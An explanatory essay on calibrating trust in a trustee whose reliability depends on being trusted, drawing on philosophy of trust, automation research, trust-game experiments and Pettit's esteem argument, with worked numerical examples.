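# When trust changes trustworthiness: calibrating trust in an agent that responds to being trusted

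## What trust, reliability and calibration mean

Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another party to do something. The usual standard is that trust is well calibrated when its strength matches how likely the other party is to do it. People who trust more than that expose themselves to betrayal, and people who trust less give up help they could have had. Engineers, psychologists, economists and philosophers all use some version of this standard, and it works well enough for a bridge or a bus timetable. It is harder to apply when trust changes how the trusted party behaves, because the likelihood that trust is supposed to match then depends on the trust.

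Suppose parents going away for the weekend are deciding whether to leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house. If they leave her there but plainly doubt her, with a neighbour looking in and a phone call every few hours, the chance that she keeps the place in order is 50%. If they hand over the keys and show that they count on her, the chance is 80%. The numbers are invented, but the case is familiar in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* quotes a version by Victoria McGeer (2008), in which the parents think their teenagers may well abuse the trust but hope that it will make them more responsible in time.

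The usual advice to the parents would be to trust the girl as far as she is reliable. If they are 50% confident in her and let it show, she will come through half the time, and if they are 80% confident and let it show, she will come through 80% of the time. In either case they have followed the advice exactly, so it gives them no way to choose between the two levels of trust.

### Reliance and trust

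To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on chairs and the weather, but many philosophers deny that this is trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Reliance doesn't require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton (1994) held that a person who relies on something happening only has to plan on the supposition that it will. For example, parents who have a funeral to attend may rely on their daughter despite a good deal of doubt that she will do what they need.

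Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that trust is reliance on another person's good will. After a poisoning scare, customers may still have to buy food from the local shop, and may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, even though they no longer trust the people around them. She also gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts (the trustor), by contrast, can be let down or betrayed by the person they trust (the trustee).

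Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. In his view, trust differs from reliance because the trustor treats the trustee as a responsible person and is ready to feel betrayed. The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought this was too broad. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook every night, and treat her as a responsible person throughout, while knowing that she has never taken on the job and would not want it to become a matter of trust. On McGeer and Philip Pettit's (2017) account, the trustor makes it clear that she assumes the trustee will prove reliable, and expects this to give him a reason to be reliable. This is manifest reliance, meaning that the trustee knows about it and knows that the trustor intends him to know. A drawback of their account is that it excludes trust that the trustee never notices, which Baier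 allowed.

Whoever is right about the word "trust", manifest reliance bears most directly on the parents' problem, because the daughter knows that her parents are relying on her and this can affect what she does. Kant's neighbours could rely on him for years without altering his hours, because he need not have known about it.

### The attitude and the act

In *Testimony and Trust*, Paul Faulkner describes a thin, predictive sense of trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well. People trust ice to hold their weight in this sense. He also recognises a thicker sense, in which the trustor expects the trustee to come through because the trustee ought to. Calibration needs something that comes in degrees and can be compared with a frequency. The trustor's confidence meets both conditions, unlike a readiness to feel betrayed, so "level of trust" here means the trustor's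 confidence that the trustee will do what they are trusted to do.

McGeer's parents have little trust on that scale, though they hand over the keys. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a possible counterexample to the view that trusting someone to do something requires believing that they will. A defender of that view can answer that the parents are only acting as if they trusted, but on either account their actions don't match their beliefs.

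Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

Reliance also differs from trust in that it responds to practical reasons. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats this contrast as a puzzle for anyone who defines trust as a kind of reliance. Having a train to catch is a good reason for the parents to leave the daughter in charge, but not a reason to think that she will behave. So they can decide to leave, but they can't decide to be confident in the same way, and she may notice the difference. Strictly speaking, she reacts to her own estimate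 of their confidence, which may be wrong.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

Reliability here means the probability that the trustee does what the trustor relies on it to do, whatever its motives. Trustworthiness is a lasting disposition to be reliable when trusted, and most philosophers also require that this disposition rest on the right sort of motive or commitment.

The political theorist Russell Hardin proposed a less demanding account, in which trustworthy people look after the trustor's interests because they want the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A trustworthy person can also fail to do what was expected,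 as when a friend misses an appointment by accident.

The definition includes the words "when trusted" because reliability can depend on trust. The daughter may have a stable disposition to live up to her parent's confidence and to sulk under suspicion, but her reliability is still 80% in the first case and 50% in the second. A question about how reliable she is is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether she is trusted or suspected.

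Writers on machines mean less by "trustworthy". Lee and See use it as another word for an automated system's capabilities. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) call an AI model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects of it, if the model can keep to that contract.

### What calibration can mean

Lee and See's definition of calibration, the standard one in automation research, is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Over-trust lies above the line and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust lies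 below it and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call this lower region "distrust", but that word suits something stronger than a lack of trust, since a person can neither trust nor distrust a stranger.

The idea of trust calibration is older than Lee and See's work, which cites Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994) for it, although *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) credits Lee and See with coining the term. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) still found no consensus on what counts as appropriate trust.

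Forecasters use "calibrated" differently. Their probability estimates are calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. This is a property of many estimates taken together, so a single weekend can't show whether the parents' 80% estimate was calibrated.

*The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reports an experiment in which each trustor estimated the probability that another player would honour their trust before deciding whether to trust that player with money. In one version of the game, a trustee who honoured the trust ended up no better off than if nobody had trusted him. The trustors' average estimate was 28%, and 27% of trustees chose to honour the trust. In a second version, trustees did gain from being trusted, and the figures were 38% and 40%. In a third version, trustors lost money if they withheld trust. Their average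 estimate was 32%, but 52% of trustees chose to honour the trust.

So the trustors' estimates were close on average in two versions and far too pessimistic in the third. Even the close averages are weaker evidence of calibration than they look, because individual estimates had a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Jacovi and Miller ask that the trustee's trustworthiness cause the trust, which neither kind of matching guarantees. They call such trust "warranted" and note that other writers sometimes call it calibrated. Their example is a user who trusts an AI model because its interface looks good. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may never be disappointed. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much.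 Their test is to measure the user's trust, make the model actually better or worse, and measure the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

In the parents' case, trust can meet some of these meanings without meeting all of them. Parents might be 80% confident in their daughter only because, on principle, they would be that confident in any child of theirs. Their confidence matches her reliability, and over many weekends she would prove reliable about 80% of the time. But it fails the causal test, because they would be just as confident in a child who would wreck the house whatever they did. Other parents of the same girl might be confident because they know she responds well to confidence, and they would be warier of a child who didn't. Their trust passes the causal test, even though it produced part of the reliability that it matches.

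### The basic trust game

Economists study the decision to trust with a two-person game. In an example from Bacharach and colleagues, the trustor knows of an opportunity from which she could make 100 on her own. The trustee could make 200 from it, and she must decide whether to tell him. If she does, he can give her 150 and keep 50, or keep all 200.

| | Trustee honours | Trustee violates |
|---|---|---|
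| Trustor trusts | trustor 150, trustee 50 | trustor 0, trustee 200 |
| Trustor withholds | trustor 100 | trustor 100 |

Three inequalities make this a trust game. The trustor is exposed, because trusting can leave her worse off (0 is less than 100). Trusting can also leave her better off (150 is more than 100). The trustee is tempted, because he gets 200 by violating her trust and only 50 by honouring it. His payoff if she withholds trust is left open, and he need not gain from the arrangement at all. For example, an escaping prisoner of war trusts a cottager to hide him, even though doing so puts the cottager's own life at risk.

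A trustee who cared only about money would keep the 200, and a trustor who foresaw this would say nothing. Real people are less predictable, so the trustor has a probability to estimate. Call the trustee's reliability p. If she trusts, she receives 150 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 150p. If she withholds she has 100 for certain. Trusting pays on average only if

150p > 100, that is, p > 100/150 = 2/3.

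In general, the threshold is the amount she risks by trusting, divided by the difference between her best and worst results from trusting. If a violation left her with 50 instead of nothing, the threshold would be (100 − 50)/(150 − 50), or one half.

Poor calibration costs the trustor money only when her confidence and the trustee's reliability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the trustee is 50% reliable, a trustor who is 60% confident over-trusts him but loses nothing, because 60% is below two thirds and she still withholds. At 70% confidence she trusts him and averages 75, when withholding would have kept her 100. Under-trust can also cost her money. If the trustee is 80% reliable and she is only 60% confident, she withholds and keeps her 100, when trusting would have averaged 120.

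People do not follow the rule closely. Depending on the version of the game, between 36% and 44% of the decisions to trust in the experiment came from players whose stated confidence was below that version's threshold. Bacharach and colleagues think a mild taste for risk and an ordinary rate of error could explain this. It also means that one can't infer a person's confidence from what they do.

The calculation assumes that p is fixed before the trustor decides anything. Lee and See's diagonal likewise assumes that trust adjusts to match the system's capability, while the capability stays fixed. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) describes calibrated trust as an exact match with a system's "objective capabilities and its actual performance". This assumption is mostly harmless for an autopilot, because the pilot's trust doesn't make it fly any better.

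If the parents play the game with the same payoffs, the two-thirds threshold falls between their daughter's two levels of reliability. If they doubt her, p is 50% and they should stay at home. If they are confident in her, p is 80% and they should go. The rule is correct for each value of p, but it can't determine which value to use, because p depends on the parents' own confidence. Bacharach and colleagues call a trustee like her trust-responsive, meaning that she tends to honour trust because she believes that others have placed it in her. The usual advice and the two-thirds rule both assume that reliability is fixed before anyone places trust, but hers changes with her parents' confidence.

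## What trusting someone can change: conduct, character and evidence

In the weekend example, the parents' show of confidence affects their daughter's conduct, raising her reliability from 50% to 80%. Trust may also affect her character, if a year of being left in charge makes her more responsible. And it affects the parents' evidence, because if they never go away, they can't find out how she would have managed. All three effects may occur at once, but different observations would reveal each one.

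The parents could detect an effect on conduct by varying how much confidence they show from one weekend to the next. If the house is in order more often on the weekends when they show trust, and she slips back as soon as they resume the phone calls, their trust is changing her conduct but not her character.

An effect on character would outlast the trust that produced it. Suppose the daughter's parents trust her on weekends for a year, and then a suspicious aunt takes over and rings every few hours. If the daughter now keeps order 70% of the time, when under the same suspicion she used to do so only 50% of the time, she has changed. But growing a year older might also explain the change, so a fair test would compare her with a similar girl whose parents stayed at home.

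The evidence effect requires no change in the daughter. Suppose she would keep the house in order 80% of the time whatever her parents felt, but they put the figure at 40% and never leave. Then some friends mention that she has looked after their house on ten weekends and kept it in order on eight. If the parents raise their estimate when they hear this, it was low because they lacked information.

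### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating trust

The cognitive scientists Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argue in *Trust Dynamics* that relying on an agent in a particular situation can change how trustworthy the agent actually is in that situation. Since this kind of trustworthiness can change from one occasion to the next, it is closer to reliability than to a lasting disposition. Trust is self-fulfilling when it makes the trustee more reliable, as it does with the daughter, and self-defeating when it makes the trustee less reliable. For example, a contractor who learns that a client never checks the invoices may start to pad them. Doubt can also be self-fulfilling. Parents who expect a wrecked house, and show it, will be right more often than they otherwise would be.

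In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone reply to the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that the word "trust" added nothing to the analysis of commerce if it only meant accepting a calculated risk. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were just a probability, but they deny that it is. A father who wants to know whether a boy can safely walk his daughter home asks his son what the boy is like, not how probable an assault is. In their model, which underlies this argument, the trustor has beliefs about the trustee's abilities, willingness, persistence and morals, among other things. These beliefs determine a degree of trust, and the trustor's tolerance for risk determines whether it is enough to act on.

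The parents' confidence may make their daughter more willing to look after the house, but it won't teach her how to deal with a burst pipe. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that being trusted can give someone a reason not to disappoint the trustor, or a chance to show what they can do. They therefore reject definitions of trust that require the trustee to stand to gain from betrayal, as in the trust game.

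The beliefs also affect what the trustor learns from the outcome. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the trustor first has to interpret what happened, so success doesn't always increase trust and failure doesn't always reduce it. If the house is tidy but a neighbour came round twice a day, the parents may credit the neighbour. If a storm blows the fence down, they needn't think any less of their daughter. A model that recorded trust as a single number, raising it after each success and lowering it after each failure, would get both cases wrong.

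This theory describes how reliance can help or harm, but only experiments can show how often it does either and by how much. The claim about objective change concerns the situation in which the reliance takes place, so it doesn't settle whether trust has a lasting effect on character. The account of learning starts from the outcome of an act of reliance, and a trustor who decides not to rely on someone has no outcome to interpret.

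### Why misplaced distrust persists

A shop manager who gives the keys to a thief will find out when money goes missing, but one who refuses them to an honest employee will probably never discover her mistake. So experience tends to correct over-trust but not under-trust, even when people would behave the same whether or not they were trusted.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this asymmetry helps explain why people underestimate each other. *The Trust Gap*, a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, gives the details. The 120 participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided, for each one, whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. If they handed it over, the money grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Since half was €15, handing the money over would pay on average if more than 50% of the strangers shared. The participants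 thought 52% would, which made the decision look close. In fact 80% shared, so handing over the money every time would have earned an average of €12.

One group of participants learned what each stranger had done, whether or not they had trusted that stranger. They raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. Another group found out only about the strangers they had trusted, as people usually do in ordinary life, and the rest received no feedback. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later account by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that neither of these last two groups noticed that their pessimism was mistaken. The strangers were on videotape, so participants' doubts could not have made them behave worse, and the experiment therefore isolates the effect of trust on evidence.

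The later account also claims that the bias "vanished" in the group with full feedback, which is too strong, because 71% is still nine points short of the truth and the original abstract reports only that cynicism was lower. The result for the group that heard only about the strangers they trusted is also odd. Unless these participants were unusually bad at choosing, most of the strangers they trusted shared the money, so they could have concluded that the strangers they turned down would have done the same. Perhaps they took the good results as proof that they were good at spotting honest people. If so, the error survives partly because feedback is missing and partly because people assume that those they turned down were worse.

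Other trust games give similar results. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that about 75% of trustees typically honour trust, and that participants underestimate this figure by 20% to 30%. In 51 seminars with senior managers from an international bank, every group underestimated it by at least 15%. However, the trustors' average estimate was far too low in only one of the three versions of the trust game described earlier. These findings all concern anonymous strangers, and people may judge their own colleagues better.

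The same asymmetry appears in general models of learning. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or a cold one. Learners affected by it can look timid or set in their ways when they are only following their experience.

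*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners can become too pessimistic about an option just by trying it less often after bad results, even if they never avoid it completely. Suppose someone scores each dealing with a new colleague whose true average is zero. After two dealings, they have ten more if the average so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. If the first two dealings averaged +1, the next ten will on average bring the overall score down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two averaged −1, the single further dealing will on average bring it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start carries more weight in the final score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the final score is on average 0.14 too low, and about 59% of learners end up too pessimistic.

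A more careful learner would give less weight to a small sample. Denrell shows that people who update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, avoid the bias on average. But at least when everything is normally distributed, if they take larger samples after a good start, most of them still end up with a belief below the average of the group they are judging, and a minority with high opinions balances them out.

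### An example with ten employees

Suppose the shop manager has ten employees and wants some of them to lock up alone at night. Eight are honest and two would steal from the till, and being trusted doesn't change how any of them behaves. She has little evidence about which are honest, and gives keys to five of them, four honest and one a thief. The thief steals in the first month, so she takes his keys back.

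| | Honest | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at the start | 4 | 1 |
| No keys at the start | 4 | 1 |
| Keys after a month | 4 | 0 |
| No keys after a month | 4 | 2 |

She began with five mistakes, giving keys to one thief and withholding them from four honest people. After a month she has corrected the mistake about the thief, but not the other four. Everyone she now trusts proves reliable, so her judgement looks excellent from her records. She may well conclude that only four of her ten employees can be trusted, when the real number is eight.

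The problem gets worse if honest people can look dishonest. Suppose each honest keyholder has a one in ten chance of miscounting the till each month, and the manager, who can't tell a miscount from a theft, takes away the keys after the first shortage. The chance that an honest employee still has the keys after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%. On average, only about one of her four honest keyholders will still have keys, although all four are as honest as they were at the start.

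If she waits for a second shortage, 66% of the honest keyholders will last the year, but a thief who steals every month can steal for an extra month. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off. Learners who adapt slowly, or remember their experiences less reliably, are less likely to reject good options too soon, but more likely to stay with bad ones.

The manager could also give keys to someone she hasn't tried, partly to find out what they are like. Leave miscounts aside, and say that an honest keyholder is worth £100 a month to her and a thief costs her £500 before she catches him. If the employee has an 80% chance of being honest, the first month is worth on average

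0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £500 = −£20.

If she considers only that month, she should refuse. But if he proves honest she can keep him on, and the later months are worth £80 each on average, so she can expect to recover the £20 during the second month. The threshold in the trust game leaves this out because it includes only the payoff from a single occasion.

Her pessimism also makes the trial look more expensive than it is. If she believes that only 40% of her staff are honest, she will expect to lose £260 in the first month and gain £40 in each later month, so she would expect to need more than six further months to recover the loss. She is therefore less likely to run the trial, though only the trial could correct her belief.

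If the employees do respond to trust, even a trial can mislead her. Suppose she gives a man the keys but counts the till in front of him every morning. She will learn how he behaves when he can see that she suspects him. With more mornings of counting, she would learn this more precisely, but she still wouldn't know how he would behave if she trusted him.

### Does trustworthiness itself depend on trust?

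One objection is that trust never makes anyone trustworthy. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a trustworthy person is one who would prove reliable if trusted. Some philosophers define her as someone who is competent and would treat the fact that someone was counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they expected. The daughter may meet this condition before her parents hand over the keys. If so, their trust makes her more reliable but not more trustworthy, because she already had the disposition they are relying on.

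Philosophers don't all accept that definition. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists as disputed whether a trustworthy person's motivation has to come from realising that someone trusts her. But even if the definition and the objection that rests on it are right, the parents' problem remains, because it concerns her reliability.

Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, observes that philosophers usually analyse trust as a relation between one person, another person and a task, but treat trustworthiness as a property that someone simply has. Whether the daughter would prove reliable if trusted may depend on who trusts her, with what and how. Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, found that people behaved less trustworthily when they could see that little was expected of them. In the experiment in *Effect of trustor vulnerability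 on trustworthiness* (2017), trustees who had recently sent back less than they received from someone else returned considerably more to a new trustor who knowingly took the risk of trusting them.

A defender of the objection can include all this in the daughter's disposition by listing how she would respond to each person and each way of trusting her. That list can stay true whether or not anyone trusts her, but it doesn't give a single level of reliability for trust to match.

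Repeated trust may also change the disposition itself. Bending a paper clip once only shows that it was already flexible, but bending it back and forth repeatedly stiffens it and eventually snaps it. Similarly, if the daughter used to be 80% reliable when her parents showed confidence in her, and after a year of trust the same show of confidence makes her 90% reliable, then what she would do if trusted has changed. The parents in McGeer's example hope for this sort of change.

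If it takes a year of trust to make the daughter trustworthy, she is not trustworthy at the start of it, and her parents' trust is part of what makes her so. The objector might reply that she was always disposed to become more trustworthy if they trusted her for that long. But a child who would learn French if someone taught her doesn't speak French yet, and the lessons are part of why she later does.

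## The desire to be well thought of as a reason to prove reliable

The daughter keeps the house in better order when her parents show confidence in her. This may be because she enjoys their good opinion and doesn't want to lose it. The philosopher Philip Pettit built an argument on this motive in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995). Her parents' trust might also encourage her or feel like a promise, but Pettit's argument doesn't depend on either effect.

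Pettit uses the case of a bus driver to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Passengers rely on the driver to keep to the route, and would do so even if he never noticed them. But suppose one of them tells him that she doesn't know the town and is counting on him to tell her where to get off. Her reliance is now manifest, and she expects it to give him an extra reason to help, so it counts as trust in Pettit's sense.

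The extra reason may make no difference to what the driver does. Pettit (2004) points out in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* that the driver may already have had enough reason. If he calls out the stops for everyone, the passenger's request only adds to his reasons for doing so. Her trust makes him more reliable only if he might otherwise have forgotten or not bothered.

### Two reasons to honour trust

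One reason the driver might care that she is counting on him is that he is trustworthy. For Pettit, this means he has a lasting trait that her reliance can engage. He may be loyal to her, if she is a friend. He may be virtuous, and unwilling to let down anyone who depends on him. Or he may be prudent, and see that cooperation will benefit him in the long run. Like Hardin, Pettit counts prudence as a form of trustworthiness.

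The driver may have none of these traits and still want the passenger to think well of him. Pettit calls this trust-responsiveness, a narrower use of the term than usual, since a loyal friend also responds to trust. The economist Pelligra (2006) notes in *Trust Responsiveness* that Pettit regards the desire for good opinion as shameful, in that few people would be proud to admit to it.

Unlike money or a coat, a person's good opinion is something the driver can have only if that person actually thinks well of him. Pettit assumes that people want to be well thought of for more than the money or favours it may bring. So the passenger has something to offer the driver even if she can't pay him.

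### The esteem argument

The argument has four steps:

1. By openly relying on someone, the trustor shows that she thinks well of him.
2. He wants to keep her good opinion, and the good opinion of anyone who sees her trust him.
3. He will lose it if he lets her down, so he has a reason to prove reliable whatever his character.
4. She can therefore have reason to trust him without prior evidence that he is loyal, virtuous or prudent.

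Pettit supports the first step by observing that people risk more by acting than by speaking. Telling a stallholder that he looks honest risks nothing, but leaving a purse with him risks losing it, so it is a more convincing compliment. Pettit also quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that to trust someone is to honour him.

The last step still requires the trustor to have evidence that people like the trustee want to be well thought of, and want it enough to resist the temptation. Pettit follows Adam Smith and many earlier writers in assuming that people generally have this desire, and doesn't try to measure it.

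Its strength matters, as the trust game shows. With the payoffs used earlier, trusting pays only if the trustee is more than two-thirds likely to honour the trust. Suppose that half of all strangers would do so because of their character, and that 40% of the rest would do so to keep the trustor's good opinion. The chance that a stranger proves reliable is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7,

so she should trust, although on character alone she should not. If the desire for esteem moved less than a third of the rest, she should keep her money. Pettit describes the trustor as shifting the odds in her own favour by taking the risk. In this example she does, but whether she shifts them far enough depends on a number that the argument doesn't supply.

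### What if the trustee sees through it?

If a trustee realises that the trustor is counting on his vanity, her trust stops being a compliment, since it shows only that she thinks he is vain. Pettit quotes the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". The trustee therefore also has less to gain by honouring her trust, because she will put his good behaviour down to a wish to impress her.

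Pettit replies that people rarely reason this way about each other. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain what others do by their character even when their situation would explain it just as well, a tendency called the fundamental attribution bias. The bus driver may know that he likes approval, but he will still expect the passenger to think he helped because he is kind. He will also assume that she asked him because he looked kind, rather than to flatter him into helping.

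This reply makes the mechanism depend on a common mistake. The reply may hold for strangers on a bus, but it is less convincing for an employee who has watched his manager tell every new recruit how much she trusts them. The trustor can make the same mistake. If she attributes the trustee's honesty to his character when he was protecting his reputation, she may go on to rely on him where nobody could find out what he did.

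A second reply is possible, because the reward for good behaviour can survive some suspicion. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, think that Elster exaggerates, and they give a simple model of what is true in his remark. People win less esteem for a good act if they were likely to be seen doing it. Let P be the probability that others see the act. The esteem it earns if they do see it, E, falls in a straight line from A, when P is close to zero, to B, when P is 1:

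E = A − (A − B)P.

The person can expect P × E on average. If B is less than half of A, this average is greatest when P = A / (2(A − B)). For example, if A is 10 and B is 2, the best chance of being seen is 62.5%. The act then earns 5 if others see it, or about 3.1 on average, whereas an act that others are certain to see earns only 2. That is still more than zero, so even a trustee who knows that everyone is watching and will discount his honesty accordingly has some reason to be honest.

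In *On Being Trusted*, the philosopher Hertzberg doubts that trust works by conveying a favourable judgement. He describes, from memory, a scene in Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950) in which the principal of a reform school sends Pedro, a boy from a street gang, on an errand with a 50-peso note. Pedro might well have pocketed the note if the principal had left it on his desk, but he takes the errand seriously because the principal has entrusted him with the money. When another gang member robs him, he is too ashamed to go back.

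Pedro's record gave the principal every reason to mistrust him, and Hertzberg thinks Pedro knew this. Hertzberg also thinks trust obliges people more when the trustor has fewer outside reasons for it. If Pedro had thought the principal was only calculating the odds, he might have tried to outsmart him. Hertzberg and Pettit therefore agree that calculation can spoil trust if the trustee notices it. But Pettit would say that Pedro wants to keep the principal's good opinion of his character, whereas Hertzberg thinks it matters more that the principal treated him as someone able to choose between honouring trust and betraying it. The case makes it plausible that people can feel bound by trust they have done nothing to earn, though a film can't settle which of the two is right.

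On any view, relying openly on someone is not always a compliment. Pelligra imagines a worker who sneaks off early and leaves a colleague to finish a job that was her responsibility. She expects him to finish it, and he knows that she does, but she is taking advantage of him.

### Indifference and temptation

Pettit argues that even a trustee who does not care what the trustor thinks may have a reason to prove reliable, because other people are often watching. If a respected shopkeeper leaves a new assistant in charge of the till, her customers will conclude that he is honest, and he stands to lose their good opinion as well as hers if he steals. Brennan and Pettit add that the incentive grows with the size of the audience, and that people care most about the esteem of those they esteem.

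The desire to be well thought of makes a trustee more reliable only if the audience admires honesty. Pedro's old gang might have thought more of him for keeping the 50 pesos. A trustee who wants his friends' esteem will be less reliable in front of them if they think honouring trust is foolish.

The temptation may also be too great. In the trust game, the trustee gets 150 more by violating trust than by honouring it. Suppose that the trustor's good opinion is worth 60 to him and each witness's is worth 30. If they are alone, he will violate her trust. Three witnesses bring the total to 150, which leaves him indifferent, and a fourth makes honouring her trust the better choice. If the sums of money were ten times larger and good opinions were worth the same to him, it would take 49 witnesses to make him honour it.

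Pettit accepts that people trade esteem for other goods, but thinks they are more reluctant to do so the less esteem they have. If so, someone few people respect may respond especially strongly to trust, while someone with many admirers would be more willing to disappoint one of them.

### Institutions and anonymity

Pettit holds that the mechanism works only under certain institutional conditions. One is that people take it for granted that the trustor wouldn't expect the trustee to come through unless the trustee was at least somewhat loyal, virtuous or prudent. Otherwise, he argues, an act of trust doesn't convey a good opinion. If a landlord would go to prison for keeping a tenant's deposit, a tenant who hands one over shows faith in the courts rather than in the landlord. Close monitoring can weaken the compliment in a similar way.

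In 2004 Pettit argued that the mechanism does not work between people who have met only on the Internet. In ordinary life, people judge each other by face and manner, by the company they keep, and by how they have behaved over time. He thought none of this evidence was available online, where one person could use many addresses and imitate someone else's. He compared the Internet to the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story.

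A trustor online therefore has no grounds for thinking that a stranger is trustworthy. The stranger knows this, so neither he nor any witnesses can take her trust as a sign that she thinks well of him. She will look to them like either an "idiot" or a "trickster". The argument is that nobody online can convincingly offer esteem, even if people care about it as much there as they do offline.

In *Trusting Virtual Trust*, the philosopher de Laat replied that strangers were already trusting each other online. In May 2005, bidders on eBay were about to buy a Steinway piano for $7,700 and a Gibson guitar for $21,000, and buyers there usually paid before the seller sent the goods. But eBay published the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other, and de Laat thought as few as five or ten negative ratings might ruin a trader. These ratings supply the record that Pettit said was missing, and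 prudence alone would lead a trader to protect them. De Laat gives esteem only a secondary role in keeping sales honest.

De Laat's example of student teams is closer to what Pettit had in mind. Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) studied teams of students around the world who had never met and had to build a website together. In about half the teams, members behaved trustingly from the start, volunteering for tasks and replying promptly, and trust then grew. Teams that began without trust almost never developed it. De Laat's explanation is that members admired whoever made the first move, since they could all see that the only alternative was no trust at all. If he is right, trust could grow without the attribution bias, and members didn't have to believe that anyone had judged their character. But they shared a task, so some may simply have wanted to finish it.

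Brennan and Pettit also qualify the claim about anonymity. Mary Ann Evans had good reason to care what readers thought of George Eliot, even if they didn't know that Evans wrote the books. Similarly, someone who has built a good reputation under an online pseudonym can lose it by cheating, while someone with a new pseudonym has little to lose. The trustee's incentive therefore depends on whether his conduct attaches to a name he wants to keep, even if it isn't his real one. Pettit had set such personas aside, and he allowed that online contact might one day provide the evidence it then lacked.

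### What esteem explains

De Laat recounts two examples from *The Cunning of Trust* that involve people who know almost nothing about each other. A new resident going on holiday gives a neighbour his house key, and a passenger trusts a taxi driver to take the shortest route. If people trusted only on evidence of loyalty or virtue, it would be hard to see how trust could begin in these cases. On Pettit's account, the new resident can hand over the key without such evidence, counting on his neighbour's wish to be well thought of, and the two may later become friends who trust each other out of loyalty. Prudence could also explain some of this, since neighbours expect to meet again.

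The desire for esteem also explains why people enjoy being trusted. If the new resident were only relying on his neighbour's existing traits, keeping the key would just be a chore for the neighbour. But if being given the key is also a compliment, the neighbour has reason to be pleased, and reason to be hurt if the resident gives it to someone further down the street instead.

The taxi is a harder case for Pettit. A passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver took the shortest route, so he could overcharge her and still keep her good opinion.

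### Wanting to deserve praise

Pelligra's version can explain why the driver might still be honest. Pelligra agrees that people want others to think well of them, but denies that this desire is always shameful or the ultimate source of trustworthy behaviour. He draws on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Smith thought people learn to judge themselves by imagining how others see them, and eventually by imagining an "impartial spectator" with no stake in the matter.

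On this account, the driver weighs the extra fare against both the passenger's opinion of him and his opinion of himself. The second still counts even if she will never know what he did. Pelligra uses this to explain why people honour trust even in anonymous dealings, where they can't observe the trustor's reaction. The account also makes the problem of the discovered motive less serious, because a driver who wants to deserve praise doesn't need the passenger to misread him.

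Pelligra distinguishes this motive from returning a favour, using what he calls the Gratuitous Trust Game:

| | Trustor receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor withholds | 5 | 10 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee honours | 10 | 10 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee violates | 0 | 15 |

A trustee who honours trust here ends up with 10, the same as if the trustor had withheld it. She has done him no material favour, so in Matthew Rabin's (1993) model of reciprocity he has no kindness to repay and will take the 15. Pelligra predicts that a trust-responsive person will honour her trust anyway. Having a favour to repay does seem to make trustees more likely to honour trust, since in Bacharach and colleagues' experiment 40% did so when they gained from it and 27% when they did not. Some of that 27% may have been generous people who would have shared regardless.

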